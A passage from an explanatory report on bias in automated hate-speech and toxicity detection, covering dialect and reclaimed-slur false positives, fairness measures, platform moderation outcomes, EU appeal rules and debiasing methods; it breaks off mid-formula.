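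Their test used only one AAE instruction, which starts with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The standard instruction without a biography is a bare command, so the AAE instruction's friendlier tone could explain some of the difference. Refusing to write something is also a different task from flagging someone else's post.

The classification results mostly suggest that dialect has a larger effect than stated identity. In Malik and colleagues' test, stating that the speaker was African American changed only 2.3% of GPT-4-turbo's classifications, while rewriting the text in AAE changed 8.5%. When Törnberg used typical Black and white first names in otherwise identical texts, models labeled the people with Black names aggressive only 1.2 percentage points more often. Developers may have trained models not to react to names and stated race, which are easy to test, without fixing the reaction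 to dialect. If so, an audit that only changes the author's name could miss most of the bias.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) is the most direct test of reclaimed slurs, though most of the models it tests date from 2024. It uses Chance and colleagues' 300 posts, which contain the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the gendered slur. By majority vote, the annotators judged about 59% of the uses reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

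The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it and WildLlama-7b. The moderation systems were OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest, Llama Guard 3 (8B), ShieldGemma (9B) and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. Over all three slurs, their agreement with the majority vote, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04.

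WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and classified only 37% of the posts correctly, compared with 41% for a program that flagged everything. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so this result is stronger evidence against using it on social media than it is about language models in general. But Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses, almost always as hate, although its policy gives no reason to flag them.

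Changing the policy helped some systems. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a program would score by passing every post. The new sentence lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. If a friendly post started at 0.58 and an insult at 0.54, average changes would lower them to 0.45 and 0.48. The detector, which had flagged both, would now pass both, correcting its error on the friendly post but missing the insult.

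Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use also improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang's setup did not allow this change for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. They also report a gain for Omni-Moderation and written explanations of its decisions, but elsewhere they describe it as returning probability scores, so it is unclear what produced the explanations.

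The low agreement is partly due to how the posts were labelled. The annotators labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the targeted group, but a model given only the post doesn't have that information. The annotators also disagreed with each other, and Chance and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.21 for the gendered slur, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The models did best on the gendered slur and worst on the n-word, so some of their apparent weakness on Black users' language may come from noisier labels. With only 100 posts per slur, a kappa of −0.1 is also hard to distinguish from 0.

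Commercial services have similar faults. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate speech in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

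An October 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, attributes both kinds of error to systems that react to vocabulary and miss what a message does. However, much of its evidence on English is old. It states in the present tense that classifiers label AAE offensive up to twice as often as other English, but its source is a 2019 test by Sap and colleagues. Its accuracy figures for reclaimed slurs, 18% to 40%, come from four systems that other researchers tested for HateCheck in 2021.

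Sabadin and colleagues also ran a new test of five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current moderation models. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Better models may therefore reduce errors for many people while widening the gap between languages. The test compared languages, so it doesn't show whether the gap between AAE and standard English is shrinking.

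### Posts that describe racism

Someone who describes a racist incident may have to quote what was said. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) collected 2,000 posts that commit subtle racism and 1,264 that recall it, and checked them with Black participants. Neural classifiers trained on these posts distinguished the two kinds with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 61% for always choosing the larger class. The text alone is therefore usually enough to tell them apart.

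A general-purpose moderation system won't necessarily use this information. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services flagged too much counter-speech (speech that answers or challenges hate), which overlaps with accounts of racism but is not the same. There seems to be no published false positive rate for a 2025 or 2026 language model on posts in which people describe racism they have experienced.

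### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not offer direct help with moving to another system, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. They handled requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the Perspective API's closure for research that relies on such services. The closure means that nobody will be able to repeat a test such as Sap and colleagues' comparison of "I saw his ass yesterday" with its standard English version, unless Jigsaw releases the API's underlying model.

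Chance and Chang expect platforms to replace Perspective with large language models. In their test, Perspective's F1 for reclaimed slurs was among the lowest, so some replacements would be an improvement, but WildGuard's was even lower. Whether a platform removes a friendly post may therefore depend on which product it buys.

### Language models and the 2016 labels

One published test ran a large language model on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but the model is long out of date. In *The Skipped Beat*, Zhang, Doan and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT from March 2023, to label a sample of 500 test tweets. Its F1, weighted by class size, was 80. Calling every tweet "neither" would score about 55 with the original class sizes. A score of 80 suggests that the model matched roughly four labels in five, although weighted F1 is not a rate of agreement.

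XLM-R, a smaller language model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the corpus, scored 89. That score doesn't show that XLM-R was better at recognising racism or sexism, because the model could also have learned the habits of the three accounts that posted most of the hateful tweets.

There seems to be no published rerun with a 2025 or 2026 model. Tests on other data suggest that newer models would still disagree with many human labels:

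- For *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), researchers compared gpt-5-mini's labels with human labels for 7,838 texts that language models had written. They matched in 86.4% of cases. The model called 748 of about 4,200 harmless texts hateful, a false positive rate of 18%.
- *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) reports agreement with human labels on parliamentary speeches. For hostile sexism, kappa was 0.64 for DeepSeek V3, 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For benevolent sexism, DeepSeek V3 fell to 0.25, the lowest of the four, while GPT-5 was highest at 0.47.

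A low score on the Waseem and Hovy tweets would not show that a model was wrong. Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers rejected most of the sexism labels they checked, and a model that agreed with the crowdworkers would score lower for it. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) includes a tweet that ends "do check my tweets before you call me #sexist". The corpus label is sexism, but BERT classified the tweet as "neither", and many people would agree with BERT.

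Researchers can separate model errors from label errors by asking experts to rejudge the cases where the model and the label disagree. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) did this for datasets unrelated to hate speech. In one set of text summaries, language models disagreed with 39.4% of the original labels, and the experts' judgements implied that 16.9% of the labels were wrong. If all the wrong labels were among these disagreements, the labels were wrong in about 43% of them and the models in the rest.

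The method would be harder to apply to the Waseem and Hovy tweets because experts disagree about hate speech too. When three researchers relabelled tweets for *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), their agreement was 0.52 for hate speech and 0.71 for sentiment about a topic, where 1 is perfect. A good test would hide the original label and the model's answer from the experts, and show them the surrounding conversation if it is still available. It should also include some tweets on which the model and the 2016 annotators agree, because they could make the same mistake.

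High agreement could also be misleading because the corpus is public, so a model may have seen it during training. Nobody appears to have checked whether current models memorised the labels. Researchers could look for signs of this in the tweets whose sexism labels Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers rejected. A model that matched the crowdworkers' judgements on new tweets but reproduced the 2016 labels on these would probably have memorised the labels.

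## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged, and when is it unfair?

The audit by Davidson and colleagues shows how often a detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus flags tweets as sexist, but not how often it is wrong. A worked example can only illustrate this, because nobody has measured the share of tweets that are truly sexist. Suppose the share is 1% among both black-aligned and white-aligned tweets, and that the detector finds 73% of the sexist tweets, as it did on held-out tweets from the corpus.

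| Per 10,000 tweets | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sexist (assumed) | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as sexist | 830 | 480 |
| Rightly flagged | 73 | 73 |
| Wrongly flagged | 757 | 407 |
| False positive rate | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| Precision | 8.8% | 15.2% |

Someone who posts ten harmless black-aligned tweets has about a 55% chance of at least one false flag (1 − (1 − 0.076)^10), compared with about 34% for someone who posts ten harmless white-aligned tweets.

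Those two percentages are calculated as if the detector's errors were independent, but they are not, because people tend to reuse the same words. If one user in ten writes in a way that triggers a false flag on 76% of harmless tweets, and the detector never wrongly flags anyone else, the average false positive rate is still 7.6%, but only about 10% of users ever get a false flag. Concentrating the errors on these users is much worse for them if the platform suspends people after several violations.

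The assumed recall hardly matters. If the detector found every sexist tweet, the false flags would fall only to 730 per 10,000 black-aligned tweets and 380 per 10,000 white-aligned ones. The definition of sexism matters more. Waseem and Hovy's criteria count any tweet with a sexist slur, and the gendered slur that Davidson and colleagues tested occurs in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. The detector flags about 96% and 94% of those tweets. If every tweet with the slur counts as sexist, and the detector still finds 73% of the other 1% assumed to be sexist, the false flags fall to about 590 and 360 per 10,000 tweets. The gap in false positive rates then narrows to 6.1% versus 3.7%.

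### Equal in which sense?

People may use different measures when they call a detector fair or unfair. Equal flag rates mean that the detector flags the same share of each group's tweets. Equal false positive rates mean that it is equally likely to flag a harmless tweet from either group. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct for either group. The detector in the worked example fails on all three measures.

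A defender of the detector could reply that the two groups may not post sexist tweets equally often. To see how large the difference would have to be, keep the white-aligned figures as they are and let s be the share of black-aligned tweets that are sexist. The false positive rates are equal if

0.73 × s + 0.041 × (1 − s) = 0.083

which gives s = 0.061. About 6% of black-aligned tweets would have to be sexist, compared with 1% of white-aligned ones. That is twice the top of Founta and colleagues' estimate for abuse of every kind on Twitter, so it is hard to believe, though a broad enough definition of sexism could get there.

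Even then, the detector would be equal in only one sense. It would still flag black-aligned tweets 1.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets. Its flags would be correct more than half the time on black-aligned tweets, compared with 15% of the time on white-aligned tweets.

If groups post harmful tweets at different rates, a detector cannot have equal flag rates, equal precision and equal false positive rates across them unless it never raises a false flag. When flag rates and precision are equal, each group gets the same number of false flags per 10,000 tweets. Those false flags make up a larger share of the harmless tweets in the group that posts fewer of them, so that group has a higher false positive rate.

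For example, suppose that 1% of one group's tweets and 2% of another's are sexist, and that a detector flags 500 tweets per 10,000 in each group with a precision of 15%. It then raises 425 false flags in each group, and the false positive rates are nearly equal, at 425/9,900 = 4.29% and 425/9,800 = 4.34%. But it catches 75 of the 100 sexist tweets in the first group and only 75 of the 200 in the second, so recall is 75% for one and 37.5% for the other. When abuse is rare, a platform can bring all three measures close together, but it may do so by missing a larger share of the abuse in one group's tweets.

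For someone who has posted nothing wrong, the false positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that their next harmless tweet will be flagged. Precision is more useful to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag. Unequal flag rates or precision can result from real differences in what people post. Unequal false positive rates are harder to excuse, because they are calculated only from harmless tweets.

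A false positive rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. If annotators mistakenly label a harmless tweet in African American English as hateful, a detector that flags the tweet is counted as correct.

### What a flag can cost

When a detector flags a post, the platform may ignore the flag, send the post to a moderator, show it to fewer people or delete it. A user with several violations can lose their account. The evidence from platforms is about detectors that were not trained on this corpus, and in much of it the effects of software can't be separated from those of human moderators.

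*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) collects several reports of what users lose when platforms remove or hide their posts. Facebook removed activist and podcast host Carolyn Wysinger's critical reply to a racist post, calling it hate speech, and warned her of a harsher ban if she posted it again. Some Black activists use slang and emojis to avoid such removals, and keep backup accounts so they don't lose their contacts. Sex workers can lose income. A transgender disability advocate said she lost touch with her communities because shadowbanning, a form of hidden demotion, kept her posts from appearing under the hashtags she used.

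Haimson and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults from an online panel to find out who loses posts and accounts most often. They recruited extra members of racial minorities, transgender and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people and conservatives. Participants said whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Participants | Lost content | Lost an account |
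|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 12% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |

Sixteen percent of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants. After Haimson and colleagues adjusted for age, income, politics and other characteristics, the odds of losing an account were 2.5 times as high for Black participants as for white ones. They mark this result as significant only at the 5% level, but the coefficient and standard error they print (0.92 and 0.26) imply much stronger evidence. The racial difference in lost content was not statistically significant.

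Conservative and transgender participants both reported many removals, but of very different posts. In a second survey, 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black described the content they had lost. Haimson and colleagues judged that 20% of the conservatives had posted clear misinformation and 10% had posted hate speech. One man had written that he hated LGBT people, and insisted that this was "just truth". Of the transgender participants, 21% had posts removed as "adult" content although the posts seemed to follow the site's rules. One of them lost a post about being gay. Of the 13 people who lost posts about racism or racial justice, 11 were Black.

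Two groups can have the same flag rate but different false positive rates, so that both lose posts equally often but one loses far more posts that broke no rule. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?*, a review of research on political moderation, found little evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives because of their views.

Some removals are hard to classify as correct or mistaken. About 15% of the transgender participants had lost posts that insulted or criticised a dominant group, such as men or white people. Facebook's hate-speech algorithms traditionally treated such remarks the same way as remarks about women or Black children, so removing them may have been correct under Facebook's rules, but error rates don't measure whether those rules were fair.

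The survey is good evidence that people experience moderation differently, but weak evidence about detectors. Haimson and colleagues could not check any of the removals and relied on participants' descriptions to decide which posts had broken the rules. The researchers also acknowledge that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. Of 200 people who described lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it, about 23% blamed a volunteer moderator or administrator, and 14% were unsure. Some gave more than one answer. Removal by "the platform" could mean removal by software, by an employee, or by an employee acting on another user's complaint.

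### Posts about experiencing racism

Posts about racism provide a better test, because researchers have measured separately how software and people react to them. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, had access to millions of posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform and compared those disclosing racial discrimination with negative posts unrelated to race. Both algorithms and users censored the posts about discrimination more.

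A later version of this research tested five widely used moderation algorithms, some based on recent large language models. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts by people who had been targets of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only saw such a post being suppressed came away with a more negative view of the community and their place in it, so a false flag can affect people other than the one who posted.

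Comparing these posts with other complaints is sensible, since an angry post about a noisy neighbour might also look toxic to a detector. The comparison doesn't rule out that people describing racism quote slurs more often, which could explain why the algorithms flagged them. That wouldn't justify the flags, because someone who repeats an insult to report it isn't insulting anyone. The researchers themselves ran the algorithms on the posts, so the results show what this software would flag, not what the platform removed because of it.

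Human flagging can be just as harmful. BuzzFeed News reported that a consultant in Oakland lost access to Nextdoor, another neighbourhood platform, for 48 hours after she accused other users of racism. Volunteer "community leads" had flagged her comment under a civility rule. Her comment included a taunt, so they may have applied the rule correctly. But a rule that penalises angry accusations of racism more readily than polite racist remarks will tend to hurt people who object to racism.

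A toxicity score may do little to distinguish Reddit posts that express racial stereotypes from replies that challenge them. Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find 3,600 such posts and 1,312 replies that challenged them with a story. To give an invented example, a reply might repeat the phrase "lazy immigrants" and then describe a parent who worked two jobs. The model agreed fairly well with three human annotators, with a kappa of 0.76 for the stereotypes and 0.72 for the replies.

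Gunturi and colleagues then scored both sets with Perspective, using a cut-off of 0.5. Perspective flagged 9.4% of the replies and 10.1% of the stereotype posts. At this cut-off, the score was nearly useless for telling a stereotype from an objection to it.

That is partly because Perspective measures toxicity, and a stereotype can be polite. Some of the replies may also have been rude. But a site that relied on this score would silence objectors at roughly the same rate as the people they objected to. At least 36% of the replies came from people who said they belonged to the stereotyped group. The true share from group members may be higher, because over half of the replies came from people who disclosed no relationship to the group.

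### Drag performers and other tests of software

LGBTQ people sometimes trade mock insults to cope with hostility. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examined how software scores this kind of talk. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the researchers ran tweets by well-known American drag queens through a popular toxicity scorer, which gave many of the performers higher toxicity scores than it gave white nationalists.

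It is easy to read too much into the comparison between drag queens' and white nationalists' scores, because a white nationalist can argue politely for terrible things and a drag queen can be genuinely rude. The scores show that the software responds to how a tweet is worded, which is a good reason not to use it alone to decide what to remove. They do not give a false positive rate or show that Twitter removed any of the performers' tweets.

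Other software tests have found similar results. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which moderation algorithms often rated non-binary users' posts as more toxic, even when the posts contained nothing harmful. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services on seven datasets, which included material about films and television, and found that across the services, text related to identity groups was more likely to be suppressed than other text.

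According to reporting summarised by Haimson and colleagues, Facebook's internal researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram would be 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias.

Unlike the survey, this study was about an automated system specifically, and its researchers had access to the company's data. But the 50% is a difference in flag rates, that is, in how often the system disabled accounts. Without knowing how many of those accounts had broken the rules, outsiders cannot work out how many Black users would have lost an account unfairly. That was a reason to continue the research, because stopping it meant the company could not work this out either.

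The clearest public test of a live platform's filter comes from Twitch, a website for live video. Streamers there can switch on AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back chat messages for a moderator to see. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private streams that only they could watch, and had chatbots post more than 107,000 comments from four hate-speech datasets. No other user could report a message, so nearly every decision they recorded came from software. (A separate filter seems to have blocked some messages before they reached AutoMod.)

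Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod filter follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one.

The researchers chose phrases likely to trip the filter, so these percentages are not false positive rates for ordinary chat. On harmless messages from the four datasets, the false positive rate was 16% at the strictest setting. Some of those messages were written to fool detectors, so the rate for real conversations is probably lower. In the test, the filter did not follow the platform's own exception for harmless uses. All the messages came from the researchers' accounts, so the test doesn't show which users this harms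 most.

### Abuse that stays up

AutoMod also missed most of the hate, catching only 22% of the hateful messages in the four datasets at its strictest setting, and about 7% in the two datasets made up of hate without obvious slurs. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed, it caught all of them. AutoMod may therefore block someone who uses a sensitive word kindly while letting through insults from people who know which words to avoid.

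Sabadin and colleagues blame both errors on systems that react to vocabulary, and warn that fixing one alone can make the other worse. If a platform makes its detector less sensitive to AAE, for example, it will wrongly flag fewer people who write in AAE but also catch less of the abuse they send each other. They admit that much of the evidence for the two errors comes from different groups of people, so the idea that the same communities suffer both is largely an inference.

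Company statistics can obscure missed abuse. In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress that AI was responsible for more than 95% of the hate speech the company took down, according to AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. That figure is the share of Facebook's removals that began with software, not the share of all hate speech that it caught. If a platform has 10,000 hateful posts and removes 400, of which software found 380, it can report 95% while leaving 96% of the hate online. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed later in 2021 included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

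Leaving abuse up can do far more damage than wrongly removing a post. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Removing hate can also change how people behave. *X under Musk's leadership* (2025) cites an analysis that found Reddit's bans on hateful communities reduced hate speech across the site.

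It also matters whose opinion of abuse a platform follows. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) uses judgements from 16,221 people in the United States to study how demand for moderation differs by gender, race and sexual orientation. It concludes that groups underrepresented among the people whose judgements shape moderation get less protection from posts they consider toxic. The participants were survey respondents, not professional moderators, so the study models what a platform might do.

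### Fewer automatic removals since 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has decided to accept more missed abuse in return for fewer false flags. In its January 2025 announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta said it would use automatic detection mainly for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and would generally wait for somebody to report less serious ones. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct.

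Meta's estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. This is not comparable to the 9% and 15% in the worked example, because Meta's figure comes from other systems and covers violations of every kind. Meta also gave no figures by dialect, race or gender, so the estimate doesn't show whether the mistakes were evenly spread across those groups.

Meta later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before, along with a small increase in bullying and harassment on Facebook, which is an expected trade-off. It is less certain that the change helps the groups in Lee's research, because human users also flagged posts about discrimination too often, and Meta now relies more on user reports.

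### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, requires a company that restricts a user's content or account to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The company must name the rule and the facts it relied on, disclose whether it used automated means, and explain how to challenge the decision. The duty covers demotion as well as deletion. This matters because unequal moderation includes downranking and shadowbanning, which users may never notice, as DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) points out.

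The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform cannot leave it to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute-settlement rules, unless their platforms are very large.

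People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same complaint system. The law therefore gives some remedy both for posts that are wrongly flagged and for posts that are wrongly left up.

These rights help individuals more than groups. Suppose the detector in the worked example ran on a platform that deleted every flagged tweet, and that everyone wrongly flagged appealed and won. People who wrote the black-aligned tweets would still have to file 757 appeals for every 10,000 tweets, compared with 407 for people who wrote the white-aligned tweets. In practice, many people would not appeal, and those flagged most often may be the first to give up.

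Official statistics might not show the gap either. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, but the law does not require them to break these down by dialect or by the user's race. An overall error rate could look acceptable even if one group were affected by far more of the errors. The Act also does not protect most people who write in AAE, because they live in the United States.

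Testing a detector before using it could reveal some of these problems. For *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency built detectors of offensive speech in English, German and Italian, and tested them on sentences in which it varied the group mentioned. Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "Jew" often made the detectors much more likely to predict that a sentence was offensive, and this happened with some harmless sentences too. In German and Italian, where many nouns have masculine and feminine forms, the predictions could also change with the gender of the word.

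The agency built these detectors itself, so its results do not show what any platform's software does. They do show that the problem with identity terms also occurs outside English and with training data other than the Waseem and Hovy corpus. A company could test its own detector in the same way, but to find bias against a dialect, it would also need harmless posts written in different dialects.

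## Can the bias be removed?

Researchers have removed part of the bias, but no published method removes all of it. They tested most methods on other datasets. Gender bias has been easier to reduce than dialect bias. In one detector trained on sexist tweets from the corpus, swapping gendered words in the training data cut the gap between its false positive rates on test sentences about women and about men from 25 percentage points to 4. For dialect, a method called reweighting brought the ratio of a detector's average sexism scores for black-aligned and white-aligned tweets closer to 1, but raised the scores for both groups.

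### Adding harmless examples

If a word occurs mostly in abusive training examples, the obvious remedy is to add harmless examples that contain it. Dixon and colleagues did this for the Wikipedia detector that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They picked the identity terms that were most overrepresented in toxic comments. For each term, they added harmless passages until comments with that term were toxic as often as comments in the whole dataset. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

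The passages came from Wikipedia articles, so nobody had to label them all. Dixon and colleagues labelled 1,000 as a check and found 99.5% harmless. They also trained a control detector with the same number of randomly chosen passages.

| | Original | 4,620 random passages added | 4,620 passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
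| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The false positive difference fell by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the control shows that extra text alone doesn't help. But much of the bias remained. Dixon and colleagues probably added up the gaps from all ten training runs, because their totals exceed 51, the maximum for a single run with 51 terms. If so, the average gap per term fell from 14.5 to 10.4 percentage points.

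The problem has also persisted after the remedy. Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, which runs Perspective. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* tested Perspective on texts about gay people written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. The detectors misjudged one harmless text that begins "Gay people are awesome".

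For the Waseem and Hovy corpus, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain "announcer", "commentator", "football" or "sport". Suppose that 200 tweets in the corpus contain "football" and that 190 of them have a sexism label. About 32% of the whole corpus is labelled hateful, so the word would stop being evidence of abuse once the 190 tweets made up 32% of all the football tweets:

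190 / 0.32 = 594 tweets, or 394 more than before

The new tweets would hardly need labelling, since at most 5% of the random sports tweets that Wiegand and colleagues read were abusive. They caution that adding them would not fully repair the corpus, because it has other biased words. Nobody seems to have published a test of the idea.

The same approach could work for dialect, but it is harder. A researcher can search for "football" but not for African American English (AAE), and random tweets in AAE need annotators who understand the dialect. Davidson and colleagues recommend addressing bias when collecting tweets, by asking whether the search terms belong to a particular group's everyday language and how common each kind of abuse is in different populations. Limiting the number of tweets per author, as Arango and colleagues did, reduces the influence of the three dominant accounts but adds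 no harmless tweets.

### New labels

Extra tweets don't help if annotators mislabel them. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators judged fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the likely dialect. The experiment didn't include training a detector on those labels, so it doesn't show how much fairer one would be.

Recruiting annotators who know AAE is a more direct solution than giving a hint to annotators who don't. Waseem's activists knew about racism and sexism but not necessarily about AAE, and their labels did not remove the dialect gap. People who know the dialect seem to agree well about what tweets mean. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers judged whether AAE tweets matched their standard English translations in meaning, and all three agreed in 91.3% of cases. Chance and colleagues found low agreement on reclaimed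 slurs, so speakers may agree less about whether a tweet is offensive.

Researchers can also keep annotators' disagreements by replacing the majority vote with a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each category. The tweet about lemon tarts would then be labelled 0.67 "sexist" and 0.33 "neither" instead of just "sexist". In logistic regression, training on the majority label moves the tweet's predicted probability of being sexist towards 1, whereas training on the soft label moves it towards 0.67, so the prediction reflects the annotators' disagreement.

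A third option is to predict each annotator's answer separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) sets up all three methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts with three labels each. Its per-annotator detector has one shared network and a separate output for each of 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. A platform could then see, for example, that most annotators would find a post acceptable but those who know AAE best would not.

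There is some evidence that using information about each annotator improves hate-speech detection. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites AnnoBERT, a system that does this. AnnoBERT improved detection most for the rarer class and for texts on which annotators disagreed.

Annotators' disagreement cannot be recovered from the published Waseem and Hovy labels, because the corpus has only one label per tweet. Keeping disagreement also preserves only knowledge that at least one annotator had. If none of three annotators realises that "his ass" can mean "him", their soft label will be as wrong as their majority vote.

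### Swapping women and men

Park and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the gender gap that they had measured in detectors trained on the corpus's sexist tweets:

- Debiased word vectors. They replaced the word2vec vectors with a version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
- Gender swapping. They added a copy of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged, keeping the labels.
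- Fine-tuning on a larger corpus. They trained each network on Founta and colleagues' 60,000 tweets, gave it a new output layer and then trained it more slowly on the sexist tweets.

The table shows the gap in false positive rates on the template sentences, in percentage points, with the AUC on ordinary test tweets in brackets.

| Method | CNN | GRU | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 (0.906) | 25.4 (0.887) | 30.6 (0.890) |
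| Debiased vectors | 33.7 (0.902) | 27.0 (0.882) | 33.0 (0.885) |
| Gender swapping | 10.4 (0.898) | 4.0 (0.879) | 9.8 (0.879) |
| Fine-tuning | 24.0 (0.896) | 18.1 (0.874) | 21.2 (0.874) |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 9.6 (0.895) | 2.7 (0.873) | 5.9 (0.877) |
| All three | 9.5 (0.884) | 5.9 (0.854) | 3.0 (0.855) |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Using debiased word vectors alone made the false positive gap larger in all three networks, presumably because the bias came mainly from the tweets and their labels. Every method lowered the AUC, but by less than four points. Some of that loss may not matter, because a detector scores higher on ordinary test tweets when it relies on words such as "woman".

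Park and colleagues report in their abstract that bias fell by 90% to 98%, but this holds only for the best combinations. The CNN's false positive gap never fell by more than 64%.

A small gap also doesn't make a detector accurate. The GRU with the smallest gap, 2.7 points, had an AUC of only 0.667 on the template sentences. The GRU with attention reached 0.912 with all three methods combined. Fine-tuning probably explains much of that improvement, because Founta and colleagues' labels cover general insults like those in the templates.

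Gender swapping can close the gap between men and women by increasing false alarms about men. For example, if the training data contained the tweet "Women can't commentate", labelled sexist, the method would add "Men can't commentate" with the same label. The detector may then flag harmless sentences about men as often as those about women. Without separate false-alarm rates for men and women, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms about women. Swapping gendered words also doesn't remove bias linked to other words, such as "football" or "Islam".

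On Wikipedia comments, deleting identity terms from the training text did not lower the false positive rate for comments that mention gay people. Word dropout, which hides some words during training, cut that rate by more than 60% and slightly improved accuracy.

### Reweighting tweets

Mozafari and colleagues tried to weaken the link between common word pairs and labels without adding or deleting any tweets. They gave each training tweet i an extra weight α_i, which is zero or more, and measured how strongly a word pair w points to a class c:

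b(w, c) = [sum of (1 + α_i) over tweets with pair w and label c] / [sum of (1 + α_i) over all tweets with pair w]

Suppose the pair "female commentator" appears in ten tweets, eight labelled sexist and two labelled "neither". With no extra weights, b for sexism is 8/10 = 0.8. If each "neither" tweet gets an α of 3, it counts as four tweets, and b falls to 8 / (8 + 2 × 4) = 0.5, so the pair is equally associated with both labels.

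A program chooses the weights for all tweets together, by making this total as small as possible:

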